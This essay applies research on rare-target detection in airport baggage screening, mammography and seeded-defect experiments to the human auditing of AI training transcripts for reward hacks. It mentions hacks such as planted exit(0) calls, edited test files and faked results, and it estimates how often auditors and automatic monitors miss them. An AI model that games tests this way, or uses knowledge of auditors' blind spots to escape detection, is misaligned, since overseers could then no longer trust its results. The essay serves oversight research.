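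Buser's one-hour test was designed partly to examine this limit. About half the screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, and the others worked for an hour without breaks. Sensitivity, measured as d<sub>a</sub>, did not fall in either group, and breaks made no difference to hits, false alarms or the criterion. The screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could matter if they had to work this way every day.

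Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month study at a European airport. Screeners in a remote room inspected real bags. Software occasionally projected an image of a fictional threat onto a bag, and the researchers measured the share of these images that screeners detected. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to an hour or stop sooner if they felt tired. Another 19 followed the usual 20-minute rule.

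The two groups had almost the same hit rate, 85.5% for those allowed longer sessions and 85.7% for the others. In the longer sessions, the hit rate stayed stable over time at low and average workloads but fell when screeners inspected many images per minute. Screeners inspected only about 15% of images at such a high workload. As sessions went on, screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search.

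An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. It did not fall at slower rates.

Both studies measured workload by the number of images a screener examined, which depends on both how quickly bags arrive and how much the screener hurries. A fall in detection at high workload could therefore partly reflect careless haste rather than pressure from the queue. The screeners in Buser's study took less than four seconds per image on average, so an auditor who spends five minutes on a transcript works much more slowly. Auditors who skim hundreds of short outputs to meet a deadline are more comparable.

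These results give little evidence that performance drops sharply at 20 minutes, and Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. They are weaker evidence that a compulsory hour would be safe, because the sessions averaged only 35 minutes and tired screeners could stop. The longest sessions may therefore have come from people who were coping well. In a survey afterwards, screeners said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average and that the best session length was about 32 minutes.

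Sessions of several hours are closer to an audit of 10,000 transcripts. Buser describes a 2007 laboratory study in which professional screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour, but a measure of sensitivity did not. Rubinstein proposed in 2020 that inspectors change how they work in long sessions to save effort, deciding faster and reporting fewer targets. If auditors do the same, part of the drop in detections comes from a change in how they work, which records of reading times could reveal.

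In Buser's field study, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in whether they detected a projected threat, compared with 1.8% for time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. But better searchers are hard to identify in advance. In research with more than 1,000 US airport officers, reported by See and colleagues, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. An employer would learn more from auditors' results on the job than from such tests.

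### The same mammograms in routine work and in a test

The clearest field evidence on rarity comes from breast-cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) selected mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without. Over nine months, they slipped these cases into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, giving each case to one radiologist. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them showing cancer, in a session of about three hours.

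| | Routine work, about 1% cancer | Test session, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers missed** | 30% | 12% |
| **Healthy cases wrongly reported** | 20% | 27% |

No radiologist reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place in the routine work. Of the 15 cancers missed in that work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to someone with the same training.

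The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the test session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful. But a radiologist in a busy clinic may have had less time or more interruptions.

The false-alarm rates suggest that more than the cut-off changed. In the standard model, with bell curves of equal width, moving the cut-off enough to lower false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses only from 12% to about 17%. Shorter searches or other differences between the settings could explain the rest of the rise to 30%. Chance could too, because the routine false-alarm rate comes from only 50 readings of healthy cases, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

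In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence did not change the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms. This area is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it measures how well readers rank cases, wherever they place the cut-off between yes and no. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in the cut-off. The 2003 result need not contradict the finding above, because radiologists can rank cases equally well at every prevalence and still miss more cancers when cancer is rare and they have to say yes or no.

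Other medical studies mostly find that rarity matters too. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites evidence that people detect a smaller share of wrist fractures and of blood clots in the lungs when these are rarer. So an auditor's high score on a practice set in which half the transcripts contain hacks may greatly overstate how well they will detect hacks in an ordinary set.

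### Reading order and long sessions in breast screening

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches and in the same order. If readers become less vigilant towards the end of a batch, both will be least vigilant for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a remedy in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres. For half the batches, one of the two readers worked through the cases in reverse order.

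The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the 596,642 women whose batches they read in opposite orders, and in 0.87% of the 597,505 women whose batches they read in the same order. The difference was not significant, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than about four cancers per 10,000 women. Recalls for further tests and disagreements between readers did not differ significantly either.

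The trial shows that reversing the order has little effect in batches of this size, but it doesn't show that long sessions are harmless. The median batch had only 35 cases, which would take about 40 minutes at the average reading time. Also, only 16 of the 46 centres had systems that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. A second reader who could see that decision might depend less on their own vigilance.

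The same researchers used data from the trial to follow readers through longer sessions (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). They analysed readings for more than a million women and counted each reader's cases since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Women recalled for further tests | Average reading time |
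|---|---|---|
| First case | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers detected. Readers became more conservative with time, but their d′ did not fall. The recall rate fell for both readers even though they worked through the batch in opposite orders, so easier cases at the end of a batch did not cause the drop. The researchers conclude that experts should be free to work in uninterrupted sessions of whatever length they choose.

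The evidence that detection did not decline is less precise than the study's size suggests. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five cases, which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 cases, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. This is consistent with no change, but also with the modest loss of detection that a stricter cut-off would cause.

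A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find such a loss. Over the first 100 cases in a session, correct detections of cancer fell by about 5% and false recalls by 19%. The study did not count missed cancers. Radiologists may also have left difficult cases for later, so time on task may not have caused the whole change. Still, the pattern fits a shift in criterion, as do the results from England and Buser's airport.

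Breaks partly reversed this shift in England. When readers first returned after at least eight hours, they recalled about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% after breaks of 20 minutes or more. So a break might make an auditor more willing to report a hack even if it did not improve their ability to recognise one.

Faster reading could do more harm in an audit than in mammography. Expert radiologists can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal, then search the most suspicious areas first. Nobody can take in a long transcript that quickly, so an auditor who sped up by about 25%, as the English readers did over 200 cases, would probably find fewer of the hacks.

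### Finding out what inspectors missed

Field studies observe real work with real stakes, but they contain few targets. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, which would include about 44 detectable cancers at the trial's detection rate. If one reader's miss rate rose from 20% to 25%, that reader would miss about two more cancers a year, too few to distinguish from chance. This is why the trial needed more than a million women.

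Researchers also need a way to find out what inspectors missed. In England, 2,046 of the women studied by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues developed symptoms and had cancer diagnosed within three years of screening, compared with 8,761 whose cancer was detected at screening. Some of the later cancers had probably been visible at screening, while others had grown since. Engineers can get similar late evidence when they discover a new kind of hack, by searching old transcripts for it and counting how many examples the auditors passed. This count will not include kinds of hack that nobody has discovered yet.

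Airports rarely get even this evidence that arrives late. In Buser's field study, nobody knew which rejected bags contained a prohibited item, so the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate. The hit rate covered only projected threats, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

Drury and Addison used a different method in the glassworks, estimating the hit rate from the examiners' checks of both rejected and accepted items:

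hit rate = (1 − x)(1 − A) / [yA + (1 − x)(1 − A)]

A is the share of all items that the inspector accepts, x is the share of rejected items that are good, and y is the share of accepted items that are faulty. In the running example, A is 97.61%, x is 199 out of 239, and y is 10 out of 9,761. These values give the correct hit rate of 80%.

In an audit, y is hard to estimate when hacks are rare. Suppose a second auditor rereads 1,000 of the accepted transcripts, which takes about 83 hours, and recognises every hack. The sample will contain one missed hack on average. The estimated hit rate is 100% if the sample contains none, 80% if it contains one, and 67% if it contains two. There is about a one-in-three chance that it contains none, in which case the first auditor appears to have found everything. In practice, the second auditor is also looking for something that occurs about once in 1,000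 transcripts, and is likely to miss it for the same reasons as the first.

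## Experiments on whether seeded defects improve detection

An employer can plant known hacks among the transcripts so that auditors come across hacks more often. If people miss targets because they expect so few, these seeded defects should help auditors find the real hacks too. In most experiments, seeds helped people find rare targets, but mainly when the targets resembled the seeds, and people often raised more false alarms.

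### Short bursts of common targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested the idea in the last of their seven experiments from 2007, in which people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people first trained on 300 images, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a weapon, without feedback. During this search, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 extra images each. Half the images in a burst contained a weapon, and people learned after each answer whether they were right.

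People missed no larger a share of the weapons at 2% prevalence than during the bursts, so rarity did not increase misses as it usually does. But they also made more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. They seem to have kept using the lower cut-off that suited the bursts. The bursts contained different guns and knives from the rest of the session, so people were not just recognising particular pictures.

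The experimenters planted 200 weapons, ten times the 20 that appeared in the ordinary images. At the same ratio, the running example would need 4,000 extra transcripts, half of them hacked, which would add 333 hours of reading.

Two later studies used bursts with people trained for the job: one with cytologists, who examine cell samples for cervical cancer, and the 2013 experiment with new airport officers. Both groups became more willing to report a target during a burst and in the images that followed, and their sensitivity also rose. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. Nobody has measured whether rarity lowers sensitivity when people read transcripts.

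The effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. For an auditor, it might last about three hours if it fades with the number of items, but it could be gone within a transcript or two if it fades with time.

### Seeds scattered through the session

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single seeds scattered through a session work as well as a burst of them. In the first of its four experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in displays of 12 shapes. Each student searched two blocks of 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of these displays contained a T. One of the blocks also had 50 extra displays with feedback. About half the students got the extra displays in a single burst in the middle of the block, with a T in half of them. The other students got them scattered at random through the block,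 with a T in every one.

Students found more of the ordinary Ts in the block with the extra displays, and the gain was about the same whether the seeds came in a burst or were scattered. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. Students also searched a little longer before declaring a display empty (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

The comparison may overstate the benefit of scattering, because the students who got scattered Ts saw 50 extra Ts and the others saw only 25. Scattered seeds would still suit an audit better, because they never take the auditor away from ordinary work for long and each one can renew the effect before it wears off.

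### No gain for a target without seeds

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. Each of the two blocks had 150 ordinary displays, and each target appeared in 10% of them. The researchers scattered 50 seeds through one block and varied how many showed each target. The table gives the change in the hit rate for ordinary targets, divided by the standard deviation of that change across students.

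| Seeds showing this target, of 50 | Change in hit rate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.82 |

When all the seeds showed one target, students got no better at finding the other. The comparison included 67 students, enough to rule out all but a very small gain. The seeds also made the other target slightly rarer, because it appeared in 15 of 200 displays instead of 15 of 150.

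Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found a similar pattern without seeded defects. When people looked for several kinds of target at once, the more common a kind was, the faster and more often they found it. People seem to keep a separate expectation for each kind.

### Where people looked

In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched displays of 24 shapes. Forty of the 50 seeds showed one target and ten showed the other. Students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets in the block with seeds and 68.0% in the block without them.

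In both blocks, students looked at about 17 of the 24 shapes before declaring a display empty, so the seeds did not make them more thorough. The seeds did change where they looked first. Students whose seeds were mostly Os went to the Qs first, and those whose seeds were mostly Ts went to the Ls. The preference lasted for about the first 12 places they looked.

Without seeds, students never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that contained one. With seeds, this fell to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the gain in detection. Seeds did not reliably change how often students looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it.

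The evidence on early stopping is mixed, because in the other three experiments students spent longer on empty displays when there were seeds. Becker and colleagues note that the eye tracker may have made students careful in both blocks, which would hide a change in when they quit. But students found more targets even in the experiment where they did not search longer, so longer searches cannot fully explain the improvement.

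An auditor who has just found several seeded edits to test files would probably start the next transcript by looking for more of them. That would help the auditor catch real hacks of that kind, but not a program that handles most inputs properly and fakes the results for the rest.

### Seeds without feedback

The fourth experiment tested whether seeds work because of the feedback that comes with them. Eighty-one students searched for Ts and Os, again with 40 seeds of one kind and ten of the other. About half the students learned after each seed that it had contained a target, while for the rest the seeds looked like any other display.

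Across both groups, the hit rate for the commonly seeded target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a significant change. The gain from seeds did not differ reliably between students with and without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeds work mainly by making a target seem more common.

The results still support giving feedback. Students without it missed about 30% of the seeds, and an unnoticed seed cannot make targets seem common. Detection of the less-seeded target improved only among students who got feedback, although that result was barely significant. Feedback could matter more in audits, because auditors may miss more than half of the subtle seeds.

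### New kinds of hack

Engineers can only seed hacks they already know about, but they most need auditors to find hacks they don't know about. If auditors behave like the students, planting dozens of exit(0) calls would help them detect exit(0) calls, which a text search can already find, but not new kinds of hacks.

The letters were an extreme case, however. Becker and colleagues chose two targets with no features in common, one made of straight lines and the other curved, and they leave open whether varied seeds from one category would help people find other members of it. Some of the 2007 results suggest they might. Chen and Howe report that people looking for any kind of tool found more of a rare tool when a different tool was common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

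Reward hacks all earn the score without doing the task, but they often look nothing alike. Auditors who find seeded hacks might learn to look for anything that fits this description, or they might learn only the specific tricks they have seen. An employer could test this by planting some of djinn's 26 kinds of exploit and checking whether auditors also get better at finding the others. Until someone has done this, planting many different kinds is safer than planting many copies of a few.

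### Known items in a labelling contest

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment that is closer to an audit, because people judged each item as a whole and got no feedback on most items. On DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform for medical images, 290 people judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, which are cancerous cells. Two-thirds of the pictures were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The rest had known answers, came with feedback, and were mixed in at random. Blasts made up 20% of the pictures with feedback for some people and 50% for others. Some people answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

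When 20% of the known items were blasts, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in their ordinary work and made false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When 50% of the known items were blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer together. The known items therefore changed how people judged the rest of their work, even though blasts were no more common there than before.

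Epping and colleagues attribute this to the prevalence that people experienced, which rose from 20% to 30% across all the pictures. The prizes may also have contributed, because they depended only on the known pictures, which people could not identify before answering. The best way to win was therefore to judge every picture as if it were a known one, which calls for a much lower cut-off for answering "blast" when half of the known pictures are blasts. An employer could deliberately create the same incentive by paying auditors according to their results on a set of known transcripts with many hacks.

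### Probabilities and recalibration

The researchers then combined nine people's answers for each picture. When 20% of the known items were blasts, a majority vote on their yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaging their probabilities missed far fewer. A "no" can mean that someone put the chance of a blast at 5% or at 45%, and averaging probabilities preserves that difference.

People's probabilities can also be consistently too high or too low. Epping and colleagues corrected them with a formula fitted to the known items:

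ln(f/(1−f)) = α × ln(p/(1−p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. Raising α pushes probabilities away from the middle, and raising β makes them all higher. With α = 3 and β = 2.8, for example, a stated 36% becomes about 75% and a stated 10% becomes about 2%.

Correcting each person's probabilities separately led to more misses. When 20% of the known items were blasts, individuals then missed about 60% of blasts and raised false alarms on only 3% of normal cells. This is probably because the correction made their probabilities better calibrated, and a single reader seldom has enough evidence to put a rare event above 50%, the level that counted as a "yes". Detection theory gives the same result for an ideal auditor who considers both errors equally bad.

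Correcting the nine-person average as well reduced misses to about 9%, while false alarms stayed at about 3%. Nine people together have much more evidence than one, but the average of their cautious answers doesn't reflect this. Before the correction, about three-quarters of the pictures with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

Nine readings of all 10,000 transcripts in the standing example would take 7,500 hours. Nine readings of the 540 transcripts that the monitor flagged would take about 400 hours, which a laboratory might consider worthwhile. The employer would also have to account for how common hacks are among the known transcripts. If half of them contain a hack, a corrected probability of 90% is right for a set with the same proportion of hacks. In the unfiltered set, where one transcript in 200 contains a hack, the same evidence implies a probability of about 4%.

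If a laboratory trains a monitor on its auditors' verdicts, the monitor will probably also miss many of the hacks they missed. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on the various sets of labels, and the networks made much the same errors as those in the labels. The networks trained on majority yes-or-no labels, collected when 20% of the known items were blasts, missed 24% of blasts.

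### When majority voting increases misses

Epping and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments in which students judged the same kind of picture. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Groups of seven students deciding by majority vote missed an even larger share, and that share rose as more students voted.

If each of three people has an independent chance h of reporting a target, the chance that at least two of them report it is

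h³ + 3h²(1 − h)

The majority of three people has a higher miss rate than an individual when individuals miss more than 50% of targets, and a lower one when they miss less than 50%. For example, the majority misses 22% of targets if individuals miss 30%, and 78% if individuals miss 70%.

Most auditors who read for rare hacks may well find fewer than half of them. The auditor who finds 22 of the 50 hacks, with 157 false alarms, is an example. Three such auditors deciding by majority vote would find about 21 hacks and raise only about seven false alarms. If a single report were enough to flag a transcript, they would find 41 hacks and raise about 460 false alarms. Both calculations assume independent errors, so the real gain from counting every report would be smaller. Counting every report is still much better than a majority vote for an employer who cares most about missed hacks.

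### Seeds or a second reader

Adding a second reader and adding seeded targets both take reading time, and Chen and Howe compared the two directly. In one condition, two people independently searched each image for a T hidden in visual noise, and a third person settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other condition, only one person searched each image, which left time for extra images that always contained a T. These catch trials came with feedback and raised the prevalence of Ts from 4% to 44%. The experimenters told people about the catch trials in advance, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

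Catch trials probably led people to find more of the real targets but also to make more false alarms, and the evidence that sensitivity improved was weak. In a second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Catch trials again seemed to raise the hit rate, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but advised against one.

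Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the results are imprecise. They also do not show that seeds are useless, because the experiments compared seeds with a second reader, not with a single unaided reader. The seeds shifted people's criterion about as expected, even though people knew their purpose, but they did not improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms. These results give an employer who can have every transcript read twice little reason to prefer seeds.

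The experimenters again used a very high proportion of seeds, about 70 catch trials for every 100 ordinary images. That ratio would mean more than 7,000 seeds in the standing example.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used seeds in everyday work for years. Threat image projection, the kind of software used in Buser's field study, typically adds a fictional threat to about 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who reports one immediately learns that it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the software as a way to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and identify those who need more training.

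Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. This is the best evidence that seeds help people in a real job, but a comparison between airports cannot easily separate the effect of planted threats from other differences in training or equipment. Performance data from the system are also classified, according to Becker and colleagues, so outside researchers can do little to check how much it helps or which settings work best.

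Seeds can also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport that contained planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags.

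Screeners might then learn to look for the flaws rather than weapons. The eye-tracking results make this more worrying because they suggest that people attend to whatever the seeds have in common. If an engineer wrote all the seeded hacks by hand, auditors might start noticing that engineer's coding style. Real hacks from earlier training runs would make better seeds, as would hacks from a model trained to produce them, like EleutherAI's donor.

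Airport screeners also see seeds far more often than auditors would. A screener who spends four seconds on each bag sees a planted threat every two to seven minutes. If the same fraction of transcripts were seeded, an auditor who spends five minutes on each would see one every two to eight hours.

### Raising expectations without seeds

False feedback can make targets seem common without anyone having to plant them. In Schwark and colleagues' 2012 experiment, people were falsely told they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. This feedback raised both detections and false alarms. People also won and lost points for their answers, which could also have motivated them.

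Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota tested feedback without awarding points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each of four blocks, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback but made more false alarms, and was no better at telling cancers from normal mammograms. Another group read that they were missing only about 16%, and performed the same as people without feedback.

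In a second experiment, people read feedback saying that they had missed more cancers and made more false alarms than average. The feedback did not make them more accurate. They made more false alarms than people who got no feedback, and they did not miss reliably fewer cancers. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest fall in misses.

False feedback therefore has much the same effect on the cut-off as seeds, without the extra reading. But an employer who copied Schwark's method in the standing example would tell the auditor about nearly 2,000 hacks that do not exist. Because auditors can reopen a transcript to see what they missed, they would soon stop believing the feedback. A seed contains a real hack, so an auditor who missed it can learn from it.

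An honest message about why the search matters may have part of the same effect. In another experiment with 40 people, those who read an emotive passage about the medical importance of the search missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. An employer could tell auditors at no cost about the harm a missed hack can do, but the effect of one passage read before a short experiment may not last in people who audit every day.

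### Why feedback helps in some experiments and harms in others

Most of the experiments in which seeding improved detection also gave feedback, but in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every item was associated with a larger effect of rarity. These findings are compatible if people use feedback to judge how common targets are. In the standing example, an auditor who gets feedback on every transcript learns that the transcript was clean 199 times out of 200, whereas an auditor who gets feedback only on seeds learns of a hack every time.

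Caruso and colleagues explain the effects of bursts and false feedback this way, and the two experiments that varied seeds and feedback also fit the explanation. Seeds worked without feedback for Becker's students. On DiagnosUs, where everyone got feedback, including more blasts among the known items changed people's judgements. The prizes could also have caused the DiagnosUs result, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

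An employer should tell auditors about seeds, especially the ones they missed, but should not confirm every transcript they correctly call clean. Even with 153 seeds, the auditor in the standing example would hear about more false alarms (199) than seeds.

Telling auditors that hacks are more common may not be a good substitute for planting them. The introduction to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a 2026 study, cites evidence that expectations from experience affect search differently than expectations from instructions. The statement would also be false, whereas an employer can plant seeds openly, as Chen and Howe did.

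### What seeding would cost

If a set of N transcripts contains H hacks, the number of seeds needed to raise the prevalence to q is

seeds = (qN − H) / (1 − q)

In the running example, N is 10,000 and H is 50. The table shows how many seeds are needed to reach several prevalences and how much reading time they add at five minutes each. The last two columns give the results for an auditor with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad and uses the ideal cut-off for the prevalence after seeding.

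| Prevalence with seeds | Seeds | Extra reading | Real hacks found, of 50 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | none | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 2% | 153 | 13 hours | 9 | 16 |
| 10% | 1,056 | 88 hours | 23 | 178 |
| 50% | 9,900 | 825 hours | 42 | 1,580 |

If a colleague takes ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, raising the prevalence to 2% adds about two and a half hours of work for each additional real hack found. Raising it from 2% to 10% adds about seven hours for each further hack. These figures exclude the work of making the seeds. Engineers can reuse seeds, but auditors may recognise ones they have seen before.

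Raising the prevalence to 10% with seeds has almost the same effect on the ideal cut-off as persuading the auditor that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the auditor already believes that, the same seeds would lower the cut-off too far. The auditor would find 46 of the hacks but raise more than 2,700 false alarms. Seeds are therefore most useful when auditors are more reluctant to report than the employer would like.

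The table is based on the optimistic assumptions that auditors adjust fully to the new prevalence and that the seeds resemble the real hacks. The assumption that seeds change only the cut-off may be pessimistic. If seeds also direct auditors' attention to the right passages, as they did for Becker's students, auditors could find more hacks without as many false alarms.

Seeds would also break up long stretches of clean transcripts. With 153 seeds, the average gap between hacks falls from 17 hours to about four, and with 1,056 it falls to 50 minutes. This might help auditors stay attentive through a long session, but none of these experiments tested seeds over several hours of reading.

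The number of seeds and hours needed also depends on where the employer plants the seeds. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 540 transcripts, of which 42 or 43 contain a hack. Raising the prevalence among them to 50% takes 455 seeds and 38 hours. The same auditor would then find about 36 of the real hacks instead of 17, but would also raise about 80 false alarms instead of six. Among the 9,460 unflagged transcripts, raising the prevalence even to 10% takes more than 1,000 seeds and 87 hours, and the auditor would find three or four of the only seven or eight real hacks there.

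## Seeded defects as a measure of what auditors miss

Employers can also use seeds to estimate what share of hacks their auditors miss. Without that estimate, a count of zero means little. Suppose auditors read 10,000 transcripts and find no hacks. If they normally find 70% of hacks, they would miss all the hacks in a set containing three only 3% of the time, so the set probably contains very few. If they find only 5%, like the ideal auditor who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the set could contain dozens, since they would find nothing in 8% of sets that contain 50.

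A check can even report zero defects because it has no way to flag the ones that are there. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. An AI judge often detected such defects, but the gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Seeding a few defects would have exposed this problem.

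### Fault seeding in software testing

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the method to Harlan Mills of IBM, who proposed in 1972 that engineers plant known faults in a program before testing it. At about the same time, Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs to train and motivate programmers. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, which showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance.

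Mills's estimate assumes that people find the same share of real faults as of planted ones. If a set contains N real hacks and auditors find a share h of them, they find about N × h. The seeds provide an estimate of h, and dividing by it recovers N:

estimated real hacks = real hacks found ÷ share of seeds found

Suppose an employer plants 100 seeds among the 10,000 transcripts, and the auditors find 70 seeds and 35 real hacks. The estimated hit rate is 70%, so the set contains about 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50 real hacks, and the auditors have missed about 15. The table shows how the precision of this estimate depends on the number of seeds.

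| Seeds planted | Seeds found | 95% interval for the hit rate | Real hacks implied by 35 finds | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 41 to 73 | under 2 hours |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 45 to 58 | 8 hours |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% | 47 to 54 | 33 hours |

These ranges cover only the uncertainty from the seeds. Luck also affects how many of the real hacks the auditors find, which widens the range for 100 seeds to roughly 40 to 60.

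When few errors are seeded, finding one more or one fewer of them can change the estimate of real errors a lot. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a program contains 80 real errors and 20 seeded ones, and a tester finds 25 errors in all. The estimate is 105 real errors if four of the 25 are seeded, 80 if five are, and 63 if six are.

Measuring the hit rate takes far fewer seeds than the thousand or more needed to raise the prevalence to 10%. But because seeds can make auditors more willing to report hacks, a hit rate measured with seeds may be higher than the hit rate in audits without seeds.

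### When real hacks are harder to find than seeds

If auditors find 70% of the seeded defects but real hacks are half as likely to be found, they find only 35% of the real hacks. If they find 35 real hacks, the detection rate for seeds gives an estimate of 50 in total, when there are actually 100. Planting more seeds would narrow the interval around that estimate without revealing the error.

Software researchers disagree about how large the error is likely to be. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and colleagues, who argued in 1987 that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* instead reports that the two were about equally difficult to find. Researchers took 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job, planted one error at a time to make 408 faulty versions, and measured how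 long the versions ran before failing. They considered the two groups about equally difficult because both included some errors that were easy to find and others that were extremely hard. However, errors of the same type were not equally difficult.

That experiment measured difficulty by running the programs, not by having people read them. A fault that rarely makes a program fail may still be obvious to a reader, so the result does not show that seeds and real hacks are equally hard for auditors to find. Faults planted by hand can also be harder to detect than real ones. An employer therefore can't correct the estimate with a standard factor and needs to compare seeds with real hacks directly.

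### Correcting for false alarms

Mills's formula uses only the real hacks that auditors found, so someone has to check the reports and discard the false alarms. If nobody can check them, the employer can correct for false alarms statistically. Auditors report a share h of the hacked transcripts and a share f of the clean ones. If p is the prevalence, the share of all transcripts that they report is

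r = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

p = (r − f) / (h − f)

In the standing example, r is 2.39%, f is 2% and h is 80%. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.5%, or 50 hacks, which is correct.

The employer has to estimate f, and when hacks are rare, a small error in f has a large effect on the estimated number of hacks. Suppose auditors wrongly report 20 of 1,000 transcripts that the employer knows to be clean. The estimate of f is then 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. If f is 1.3%, the formula gives about 140 hacks, and if f is 3.1%, it gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, but such a zero is not evidence that a set is clean. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*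 (2026) points out that the estimate also becomes unstable when the hit rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Zhang and colleagues note that if a check flags nothing, no correction can recover the true number of defects.

Checking the reports works much better for rare hacks. At ten minutes each, a colleague can check all 239 reports in about 40 hours and confirm that 40 are real. Dividing 40 by the hit rate of 80% again gives 50 hacks, and this estimate doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate.

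### How many seeds it takes to compare auditors

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance.

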